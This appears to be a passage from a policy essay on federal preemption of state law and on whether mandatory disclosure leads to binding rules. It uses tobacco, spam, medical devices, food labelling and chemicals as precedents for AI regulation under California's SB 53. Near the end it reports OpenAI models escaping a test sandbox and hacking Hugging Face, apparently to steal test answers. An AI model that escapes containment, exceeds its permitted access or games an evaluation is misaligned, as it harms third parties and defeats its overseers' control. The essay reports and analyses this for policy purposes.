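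This explanation probably accounts for much of the fall in smoking. It also weakens the claim that the 1965 label led to the 2009 act. The leaked documents, the FDA's defeat in court, Philip Morris's support and the 2008 elections all came between the two laws, and each was a more immediate cause of the act than the label was. Congress also added the act's main provision, the FDA's power over tobacco products, to the law under which the agency regulates food, drugs and medical devices, rather than to the labelling law.

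The first law may still have helped. It required annual reports to Congress on the evidence about smoking, and its warning on every pack let people who would never read a scientific report see the government's view of the danger. But it also helped cigarette companies, which could point to the label when they argued in court that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it.

Even if the rival explanation is right, the ceiling may still have done harm. The damage from a preemption clause depends on how much it leaves to the states, and campaigners succeeded partly because Congress had left them other ways to act. If the 1969 act had barred every state measure "based on smoking and health", not just those on advertising and promotion, it could have blocked the indoor smoking bans as well.

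### What carries over to AI

The closest AI equivalent to the 1965 act would be a federal law that required safety frameworks and stopped states from requiring anything more. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws are more like the FTC's rule and the state proposals of 1964 and 1965, which came before the 1965 act and helped to provoke it. Tobacco is therefore better evidence about the dangers of a weak federal law than about whether California should have passed SB 53.

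Three lessons should apply to such a federal law. First, a preemption clause can turn out much broader than anyone expected, as happened when the 1969 act changed "statute or regulation" to "State law". Second, judges may treat a weak law as a sign that Congress did not want a stronger one, so its drafters would be wise to specify which powers existing agencies keep. Third, an expiry date can force Congress to return to a subject if regulators are ready to act when it arrives. Two federal agencies and the California Senate were ready in 1969; otherwise the industry would have had little reason to bargain.

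The differences are at least as important. By 1964 there were more than 7,000 publications on smoking and health, and later research strengthened the Surgeon General's conclusions. Researchers still disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and they cannot resolve this by counting past catastrophes. An AI company can therefore dispute the need for stricter rules more plausibly than a cigarette company could in 1969.

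Smoking also had many identifiable victims. The Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed more than 20 million premature deaths in the United States to smoking over the previous half-century. People like Rose Cipollone could sue, and their lawsuits uncovered evidence that no disclosure law had produced. Some people already sue AI companies over harm from chatbots, but the frontier laws are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened and so have no victims who could sue.

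Cigarettes changed little between 1965 and 2009, so lawmakers who missed one opportunity could use the same evidence at the next, and a rule drafted in one decade still made sense in a later one. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule about today's models could be out of date before a second law amends it.

Smoking harms people gradually, one person at a time. People died during the 44 years between the 1965 labelling law and the stronger law of 2009, but the 2009 law could still protect everyone who had not yet fallen ill. An AI catastrophe could kill many people at once, before any stronger law passed. With the same 44-year gap, a first AI law passed in 2025 would lead to federal regulation of AI products in 2069.

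## When federal law overrides stronger state law: spam, medical devices and food

Tobacco is one of many industries in which Congress has overridden state law. Untereiner (2007), a lawyer who defended preemption before a Senate committee, cited a survey that counted about 439 significant federal preemption statutes between 1789 and 1992. Some preemption laws have replaced strict state rules with weak federal ones, as critics of SB 53 fear, while others have given the whole country stricter rules than most states had.

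### How courts decide which state laws survive

Congress can override state law with a clause that says which state rules it displaces. Lawyers call this express preemption. Courts can also find implied preemption when no clause covers a state law but the law still clashes with the federal scheme. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, describe several forms of implied preemption:

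- In field preemption, federal regulation is so extensive that it leaves no room for state rules, as in nuclear safety.
- In impossibility preemption, a company cannot comply with both the federal and the state rule.
- In obstacle preemption, a company could comply with both, but the state rule would frustrate what Congress was trying to achieve.

Many express clauses bar state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied this phrase to strike down even state rules that companies could easily follow alongside the federal ones. A state rule that matches the federal one usually survives, and the state may let injured people sue companies that break it. The word "requirement" normally covers duties that judges enforce in damages suits as well as those that legislatures write.

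Judges disagree about these clauses. Legal Planet's *Federal Preemption* describes how one federal appeals court ruled that a federal appliance-efficiency law overrode Berkeley's ban on gas connections in new buildings, while another court let New York City keep a similar ban.

Congress often adds a savings clause, which protects some state laws from preemption. Some clauses preserve any state law that is consistent with the federal one, and others allow a company to be held liable under state law even if it met the federal standard. Courts can still find a state claim preempted despite a savings clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. The federal safety law had a savings clause for damages suits, and the Supreme Court agreed that the law's express preemption clause did not block hers. She still lost, because federal regulators had deliberately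 let car makers choose between airbags and other restraints, and her suit would have undermined that policy.

### Why companies start asking for federal regulation

Most companies would rather have no regulation, but once several states are about to regulate, they may decide that a single federal law is the next best thing. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian made this argument in a 1985 article on the origins of federal environmental law. They thought the car and soft coal industries had helped bring about the first major federal air pollution laws because these industries faced state laws that were inconsistent and getting stricter.

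DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, called this "defensive preemption" and applied it to climate policy. They added that state laws can also lead environmental groups to seek a federal law, because state action leaves them unsatisfied. Congress then faces demands from both sides, which they call "hitting the regulatory sweet spot".

An industry that opposes regulation should switch to supporting a federal law once strict state laws become likely enough. Suppose, for illustration, that state laws would cost it $100 million and a federal law replacing them would cost $20 million. If the state laws have a 10% chance of passing, their expected cost is $10 million, and the industry should oppose both. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is $50 million, and the industry should lobby for the federal law. It would want ceiling preemption, since under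 a federal floor it could still have to pay for stricter state rules.

The same calculation explains why strict state laws can lead to either a weak or a strong federal law. The industry would prefer the law that costs it $20 million, but it should also accept one that costs $45 million if the alternative is to wait for the states. Which one passes depends on whether legislators who want strict rules can block the cheaper one.

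State pressure may also fail to produce a federal law. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to create a trading scheme for greenhouse gas emissions soon. The House passed one in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Johnston (2014) offers an explanation in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*. In his account, industrial states that were already reducing air pollution supported national standards in 1970 partly because the standards would burden less developed states that competed with them for factories. Most states stood to lose from a climate law, so no similar majority formed.

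### Spam

California's first spam law, from 1998, was mild. It required unsolicited advertisements to carry the label "ADV:" and offer a way to opt out, according to FindLaw's *California's New Aggressive Anti-Spam Law*. By 2003 the legislature estimated that spam made up about 40% of American e-mail. That September the state replaced the old rules with SB 186, which banned commercial e-mail to or from California unless the recipient had consented or already did business with the advertiser. Recipients could sue both the sender and the advertiser.

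Within California, then, a weak law gave way to a strong one in five years. But Congress intervened before the strong law took effect.

Before California's governor signed SB 186, InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Bills Stalling in House* reported that Congress seemed unlikely to pass a federal spam bill in 2003. After he signed it, e-mail marketers began lobbying for less restrictive federal bills that would override state laws, according to InternetNews' *Marketers to Ask Feds to Quash California Anti-Spam Law*. The president of one mailing-list management company said that SB 186 would have made his whole business illegal if it had been based in California. Archie (2003), in *Spam Gets Canned*, wrote that marketers pressed Congress to finish before SB 186 was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. President George W. Bush signed the federal law on December 16, and it took effect on the same day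 that SB 186 would have.

The *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* lets companies e-mail advertisements to anyone who has not objected. They must identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and stop within ten business days if the recipient opts out. The FTC, state officials and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients cannot. The act overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial e-mail, except for rules against falsity or deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Anti-Spam Legislation* (2003) counted 36 states whose spam laws the act would preempt. Many of those laws had let consumers sue, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law* (2004).

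This is a nearly pure case of defensive preemption. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* attributed the act's strong industry support to its override of state law. The timing suggests that California's SB 186 revived the federal bill, which a Senate committee had already approved in July.

The federal standard was weaker than California's, and state attorneys general opposed it as full of loopholes. It is less clear how much protection people lost. Congress found that most spam was fraudulent or deceptive. Criminals who hid their identity would probably have ignored California's consent rule too, so people mainly lost protection against advertisers who obey the law. Congress also had a good argument for uniformity, because senders cannot tell from an e-mail address which state its owner lives in.

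The act has barely changed, although Congress provided opportunities to revise it. Congress asked the FTC for a plan for a national do-not-e-mail list, and for a report within two years on whether the act needed amending. In 2004 the FTC advised against the list, partly because spammers could use it to find working addresses. An official compilation of the act from February 2020 lists no amending law.

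In 2017 the FTC asked the public whether to change its own rule under the act. Eleven of the 92 comments it considered were very critical, with phrases like "too weak" and "an abject failure". Dan Balsam, a lawyer who makes a living by suing spammers, told Krebs on Security (2017) it was ridiculous that the act, unlike Canada's law, allowed spam until people opted out. He also objected to Congress taking over the states' authority. The FTC kept the rule unchanged in *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Rule* (2019). It refused to shorten the ten-day period because nobody had provided evidence that the delay hurt consumers.

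Kelley Drye's *FTC Opts Out of Updating Anti-Spam Rule* notes that the FTC also cited its limited authority. The agency could have shortened the deadline for honoring opt-outs, but only Congress could bring back a consent requirement. The act also prevents the FTC from using its general rulemaking power to require a label such as California's old "ADV:".

The exception for deception has nevertheless preserved some state law. Washington State bans misleading subject lines, and recipients could still sue under that ban in 2025, more than twenty years after CAN-SPAM. That year the state's Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the clothing retailer Old Navy, that the ban covers false claims about how long a sale will last.

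### Medical devices

Until 1976 the federal government left the regulation of new medical devices largely to the states. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths, and thousands of women sued. California had begun requiring approval before companies could sell new devices. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA the role of approving new devices and barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA can exempt a stricter state rule if the state applies.

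The riskiest new medical devices need full approval, for which the company must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most others that need review go through a quicker process, in which the company shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court cited estimates that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 hours on a quicker review. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices through the quicker process and gave full approval to 32.

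This difference decided who could still sue. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 when her pacemaker failed, and she sued its maker, Medtronic. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as equivalent to older models. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her case proceed because this clearance had not imposed specific safety requirements on the pacemaker's design.

Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic catheter burst in his artery during heart surgery. The FDA had fully approved the catheter, and his doctor had used it in ways the label warned against. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law blocked his claims about the catheter's safety. The Court reasoned that full approval imposed federal requirements on the device, and that a jury finding the design unsafe would in effect add a state requirement. Patients may still sue if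 a company broke the FDA's rules and state law provides a matching claim.

The federal standard for fully approved devices was therefore strict, and most states had nothing comparable. Patients mainly lost the right to compensation when an approved device injured them. The public may also have lost information, because lawsuits can uncover a company's internal documents, as they did for tobacco. The quicker route to market was much weaker. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded in 2011 that this route could not assure safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it. Patients could still sue over devices sold through this route, and in 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle claims over one of them, a metal hip implant.

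Device regulation kept changing. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths linked to devices, and in 2022 it added cybersecurity requirements. The FDA can also write new rules and change the class of a device. But Congress did not restore the lost right to sue, and the bills Democrats introduced in 2008 and 2009 to reverse *Riegel* did not pass. The dispute was partly over the powers of agencies. In *The Emerging Threat of Regulatory Preemption*, Vladeck (2008) accused the Bush administration of a quiet campaign to claim that routine agency decisions blocked damages suits.

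### Food labels

Congress has overridden state food labelling laws with both a strong federal standard and a weak one. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the history of each.

In the late 1980s, many states considered requiring their own nutrition labels. Food companies feared having to follow many different rules and asked Congress to preempt state requirements. State leaders worried that federal rules would be weak and enforcement distant, and the first Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary. Congress won the administration over by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change. The resulting Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged food. It left states free to require safety warnings, and the FDA has since used its powers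 to require that labels list trans fat and added sugars.

Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on food made with genetic engineering. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Vermont's law took effect on July 1, 2016, and President Obama signed a federal law overriding it later that month.

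Fu and Phillips-Robins call the federal standard far weaker. Vermont required words on the package, whereas the federal law also let companies use a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and it did not provide for federal fines or recalls. The state requirements ended at once, but the Department of Agriculture did not finish its rules until December 2018, and companies did not have to follow them until January 2022. So no mandatory label applied anywhere in the country for more than five years.

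It is harder to say that overriding Vermont's labeling law made anyone less safe. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food carried no additional risk, and many people thought prominent labels would mislead shoppers. Vermont's law required stronger disclosure, but it was not necessarily better policy. A state law on frontier AI could also go too far, so a weaker federal law does not prove that Congress made a mistake.

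The main challenges to the federal standard have been lawsuits. Retailers and consumer groups sued over the phone codes and the department's exemption for highly refined foods, such as some sugars and oils. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the department was wrong to exempt those foods. The lawsuits could make the department follow the federal law more closely but could not restore Vermont's law.

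### Where state pressure raised the federal standard

California adopted the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Car makers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case and no other state needed limits. They changed their position when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own rules. In 1965 Congress authorised national emissions standards, and in 1967 it overrode state standards but let California apply for a waiver to keep stricter ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could accept two sets of rules but not more.

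The waiver kept some pressure on the federal government. California could test a stricter standard in a large market, and a 1977 amendment let other states copy it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which grants the waivers, later adopted several of California's standards or close equivalents. More than a dozen states adopted California's recent clean vehicle rules, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025).

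But the federal government can also cancel a waiver. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions cancelling waivers for California's rules on electric cars, electric trucks and pollution from diesel engines. Congress had passed them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel a recent federal rule and stops the agency from issuing one that is substantially the same. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both advised that waivers were not rules under that act. California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing, arguing that Congress had used the wrong procedure.

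Truck makers also sued in August 2025 to get out of an agreement to follow California's standards. The Trump administration joined their lawsuit, and in October a federal judge temporarily stopped California from enforcing the agreement.

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which was the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. According to Law360's *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate* (2026), states will probably try to fill the gap, and courts would then have to decide how far the Clean Air Act still stops them when the EPA says it has no authority to regulate.

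The 2016 chemicals law is another case of a higher federal standard. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to choose the least burdensome way of controlling a dangerous chemical. In 1991 a court struck down most of the agency's ban on asbestos, and the EPA rarely used its power to restrict existing chemicals after that. States began acting instead, for example by banning certain flame retardants and baby bottles containing BPA, a plastic ingredient. Chemical companies then supported a federal reform.

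The terms took years to negotiate. A 2013 bill would have overridden a wide range of state rules, and state attorneys general and California's Senator Barbara Boxer objected. Congress passed the final act in June 2016 with large majorities from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" test and made the EPA review existing chemicals by set deadlines, judging their risks without considering cost. It also preserved state restrictions that predated April 22, 2016, and let states keep requiring companies to report or disclose information. In 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban the only type of asbestos companies still imported.

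Like the 1969 cigarette law, this law raised the federal standard but limited future state action. States generally cannot add restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA evaluates it, which can take three years or more. If the agency finds no unreasonable risk in the uses it studied, states cannot restrict those uses for the same reasons unless they get a waiver.

### Why some standards improved and others did not

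| Federal law | Strength of the federal standard | Who could tighten it | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions, 1965 and 1967 | Weaker than California's at first, then stricter | The EPA and its predecessors | California's waiver, and from 1977 other states' right to copy its standards |
| Medical devices, 1976 | Strict for full approval, weak for the quicker route | The FDA | Exemptions on request, and some damages suits |
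| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Strict | The FDA | Enforcement of the federal standard, and safety warnings |
| Spam, 2003 | Weaker than California's | Mostly Congress | Rules against deception, and general laws on matters such as fraud |
| Chemicals, June 2016 | Stricter than the old federal law | The EPA | Existing restrictions, reporting rules and waivers |
| Genetically engineered food, July 2016 | Weaker than Vermont's | The Department of Agriculture, within narrow limits | Requirements identical to the federal ones |

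An agency's power to update the rules makes the clearest difference. The FDA could add trans fat to the nutrition label without asking Congress, but the FTC could not require consent for commercial e-mail, even if many people asked for it. Later administrations may give up such power, and courts may limit it. For decades the EPA used its authority over vehicle emissions to tighten standards, but it now says it lacks part of that authority.

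A savings clause matters most when it lets states set stricter standards. California's waiver did this for cars, which kept pressure on federal regulators. CAN-SPAM's exception for deception protects people from fraud, but it doesn't let states show that a consent rule can work.

As with tobacco, a weak federal standard can do less damage if it overrides a narrow set of state laws. The spam law overrode only rules about one kind of message. A clause overriding every state law on AI could stop states from responding to harms that the federal law does not address.

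The device cases show why a federal AI law's effect on lawsuits needs to be considered separately from its safety standards. Even a law with demanding standards for developers could leave people worse off if it blocked lawsuits over harm that the standards failed to prevent. A clause that bars any additional state "requirement" would probably block such lawsuits unless Congress said otherwise.

Bargaining power may explain all of these differences. Legislators who wanted strict rules got better terms on nutrition labels and chemicals after refusing weaker ones. Marketers needed a spam law within three months but conceded little to get it, perhaps because Congress also wanted to tell annoyed voters that it had acted. Six well-known cases cannot show which factor matters most, and they leave out most of the industries where states acted and Congress never did.

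### How soon and how widely to preempt

The history of older technologies favours waiting. Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that the United States has always divided authority over an important new technology step by step, as problems appeared. Cities regulated electricity at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress gave a federal commission authority over wholesale sales across state lines and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have designed this division in the 1880s, when power stations served customers no more than a few miles away.

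Bullock also shows that famous preemption laws were narrower than people often assume. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left them free to regulate matters such as airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage. The medical device clause is much broader, but it comes with detailed federal regulation.

Fu and Phillips-Robins similarly conclude that when Congress overrides state rules, it normally replaces them with a federal one, and that it rarely takes over a whole policy area. They think preemption works best after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. They think Vermont's experience suggests that Congress can act quickly when one state goes too far, which weakens the argument for stopping states in advance.

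Bullock argues that the states' power to regulate also makes a bargain possible, because an industry that fears state laws has a reason to accept federal regulation in exchange for preemption. If Congress blocks the states first and promises federal rules later, it loses its main incentive to write them. He therefore wants each preemption clause to match the accompanying federal policy. A federal law on transparency and whistleblowers, for example, would displace only state laws on those subjects.

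Uniform rules also have advantages. Untereiner argues that federal regulators have a national perspective and technical expertise that city officials, state judges and juries often lack, and that businesses usually find one rule far easier to follow than many. This argument fits frontier AI better than most uses of AI, because developers sell the same models across the country and federal agencies can recruit experts on weapons and national security more easily than states can. Bullock, like Fu and Phillips-Robins, opposes overriding state AI law in general but thinks the federal government has a strong claim to regulate the development of these models.

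Early preemption also has a reasonable defence. Bullock accepts that states can regulate a new technology too soon, with harmful rules that are then hard to remove, and that a polarised Congress may find it harder to preempt laws one at a time than it did in the twentieth century. But federal rules can be just as hard to remove, and they apply in every state. Another reason for caution is that large technology companies have often opposed serious federal privacy bills that would have given them the uniformity they asked for, as Alvarez points out. This suggests that some of them care at least as much about how strict the laws are as about how many there are.

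A time limit would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong rule. It would also bring companies back to Congress to bargain, as the expiry date in the 1965 cigarette law did. Bullock prefers a limit of about two years for AI, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote.

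## Whether mandatory disclosure leads to binding rules

An expiry date can bring legislators back to a subject, but they still have to work out what a stricter rule should require. Supporters of SB 53 hope to learn this from its disclosures. In their Carnegie Endowment report on the law, Ziosi et al. write that this could ease an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

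For disclosure to produce a binding rule in this way, four things have to happen:

1. A legal duty makes companies report the same facts in the same form, so that outsiders can compare them.
2. Someone with enough time and skill analyses the reports.
3. The analysis reveals a problem that people did not know about or could not prove.
4. A legislature or agency with the power to act writes a rule to deal with it.

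The process can fail at any stage. The law may define a reportable event too narrowly, or companies may describe their practices too vaguely to compare. Officials may file the reports without studying them. A worrying pattern in the data may have an innocent explanation. Even when the problem is clear, legislators may respond by asking for more disclosure. If each stage had a 70% chance of following from the one before, only about a quarter of disclosure laws would lead to a binding rule.

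Companies may also fix a problem themselves once they have to publish it. A binding rule could then seem unnecessary, or it could be easier to pass because complying would cost companies less.

### Toxic chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following August, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in October 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. The law required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report how many pounds of each of about 300 chemicals they released into the air, water and land each year, but it did not limit those amounts.

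In the summer of 1988, plants filed their first reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, which showed that they had released about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. The same summer, Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. The EPA published the national figures in June 1989. The economist James Hamilton later found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value the day the figures came out.

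A binding rule soon followed. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act had required the EPA to identify hazardous air pollutants and set limits based on their health effects, but in twenty years the agency had regulated only seven. In November 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and ordered the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved. The EPA cited the 2.7 billion pound figure to explain why the new law was needed.

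This sequence matches the theory well, but Bhopal helped to cause both laws. Legislators had also known for years that the EPA's programme for toxic air pollutants was failing. The 1990 law also dealt with acid rain and smog, which the inventory did not measure. By the time it passed, George H. W. Bush had promised action on clean air in his presidential campaign. George Mitchell, who wanted a new law, had also replaced Robert Byrd, who had resisted one, as Senate majority leader. The inventory probably strengthened the case for the law's provisions on toxic chemicals, but Congress might well have passed some version of them without it.

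The inventory also let plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, a weakness that matters for AI. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the reductions companies reported. Anyone who relied on the reports alone could have concluded that releases were falling faster than they were.

### Mortgage lending

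The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 came from a campaign against redlining, the practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods, often those where most residents were black. Banks and savings institutions in metropolitan areas had to disclose the number and total value of the mortgages they made in each area. Community groups used such figures to argue for the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977. Under that act, when a bank asked to merge or open a branch, regulators had to consider how well it served its whole community, including poorer areas.

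The disclosures did not show who had applied for a loan and been refused. In May 1988 the journalist Bill Dedman used the disclosures for a series in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, which reported that Atlanta's banks and savings institutions made five times as many loans per household in white neighbourhoods as in black ones with similar incomes. In August 1989 Congress expanded the act to require lenders to report each application, their decision, and the applicant's race, sex and income. The first results, for 1990, showed that lenders had refused 34% of black applicants for conventional home loans and 14% of white applicants.

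Lenders replied that the data could not prove discrimination because it left out credit histories and debts. To test this, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked local lenders for 38 more pieces of information on each application in a sample from 1990, and analysed about 3,000 applications. In October 1992 Alicia Munnell and her colleagues reported that the added information explained much of the gap in refusal rates, but not all of it. A black or Hispanic applicant with the same recorded finances and property as the average white applicant had about a 17% chance of refusal, compared with 11% for the white applicant. Other economists found errors in the data and disputed the result, but lenders could no longer dismiss the gap by pointing to missing information.

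Lending discrimination was already illegal, so the disclosures mainly helped the government enforce existing law. After the Atlanta series, the Justice Department investigated a local lender, Decatur Federal, and in September 1992 obtained a settlement that included $1 million for 48 rejected black applicants. In 1995 regulators rewrote the rules under the Community Reinvestment Act to judge banks more by the loans they made and less by their procedures. The mortgage data made this practical, but President Clinton had also asked for the change, and banks had complained about paperwork under the old rules.

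Disclosure can work too slowly. A later expansion of disclosure required lenders to report, from 2004, which of their loans carried unusually high interest rates. The Federal Reserve adopted stricter rules for such loans in July 2008, after the subprime mortgage market had collapsed.

### Trans fat

Food companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, to improve texture and keep food fresh longer. By the early 1990s, feeding trials and large health studies had linked trans fat to heart disease. In July 2003 the FDA ordered companies to list trans fat on nutrition labels from January 2006. Many changed their recipes so they could print a zero, which the rule allowed for anything under half a gram per serving. The FDA estimated that the average American's daily intake of artificial trans fat fell from 4.6 grams in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012.

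In June 2015 the FDA determined that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe" and gave companies three years to stop most uses. It could do this under a 1958 law, without asking Congress for new powers.

The label helped mainly by making the later ban cheaper to comply with. Companies that had already replaced the oils had little reason to fight a ban, and some stood to benefit if their competitors had to replace them too. The label added little evidence of harm, because scientists already had that evidence.

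Restrictions on restaurants in New York City and California provide a rival explanation, because they showed national chains and their suppliers that they could manage without artificial trans fat. In 2005 New York's health department asked restaurants, which did not have to print nutrition labels, to stop using it voluntarily. About half of them used it before the campaign, and about half still did afterwards. The city's Board of Health then voted in December 2006 to restrict it, and the restriction took full effect in July 2008. Researchers found that the trans fat in an average lunch from a fast-food chain fell from 2.9 grams to 0.5 grams. California passed its own restaurant ban in 2008.

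A lawsuit may also have hurried the FDA. Fred Kummerow, a scientist who had studied trans fat for decades, asked the agency in 2009 to ban it and sued in August 2013 because he had received no answer. The FDA announced its preliminary decision three months later. Labelling probably made that decision easier, but it was not the only pressure on the agency.

### Disclosure as a substitute

These three cases are famous partly because regulation followed. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think disclosure more often takes the place of regulation. In a 2011 article and their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that legislators like disclosure because it lets them respond to a scandal without spending much public money or imposing difficult trade-offs. It appeals both to people who want to protect consumers and to people who dislike government control. When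 a disclosure law fails, legislators tend to blame its wording and require a longer or clearer disclosure.

Most of their evidence concerns documents for ordinary people, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, which few people read or understand. SB 53's safety frameworks have a small expert readership, so this objection applies less to them. The political objection still applies in full, because a legislator can vote for disclosure and claim to have dealt with AI risk whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

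Disclosure can also make behaviour worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in experiments published in 2005. Participants earned money for accurately guessing the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Some of the advisers who earned more for high guesses had to disclose this conflict of interest.

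| Condition | Average value suggested by advisers | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Adviser paid for a high guess, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Adviser paid for a high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed their conflict of interest. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, and they made larger errors than people who did not know. Cain and his colleagues suggested that disclosure made advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning, and gave them a reason to exaggerate if they expected people to discount their advice.

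An AI developer that has disclosed a risk might similarly feel freer to take it. But the experiments were brief and involved strangers, while developers face rivals, journalists and experts who can examine their statements for months. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, whereas the advisers only had to disclose.

### What SB 53 produced in its first year

When SB 53's duties took effect on January 1, 2026, several large developers had already published voluntary frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic kept its policy as a voluntary commitment and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The law therefore made it harder for these companies to withdraw or ignore a public framework, but much of what they published was not new.

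The first well-known allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI had released this one without them.

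OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company held that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act independently for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law sets such a low standard. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law. It has not publicly announced a penalty against any developer under SB 53.

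In this dispute, the law allowed an outside group to compare a company's conduct with its published promise and point to a possible breach of state law. But the law's effect was limited because the company had written the promise itself and could offer its own reading of an unclear passage. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that California would have no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports and tips.

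A much more serious event that summer fell outside the law's reporting duty. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions.

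At a state Assembly hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the law's category for deceptive models excludes behaviour during tests designed to provoke it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) had noted that late amendments limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Legislators softened the bill to get it passed, and this also reduced the evidence it could produce.

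People learned about the hack in other ways. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged days later that its models were responsible. A group of state attorneys general cited press coverage and Hugging Face's technical report in an August 4 letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. They could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

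The state has not published how many incidents developers have reported, and its first anonymized summary is due in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have had nothing to report or are ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

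### Stricter proposals without the reports

California is nevertheless considering much stronger rules. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, thought such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

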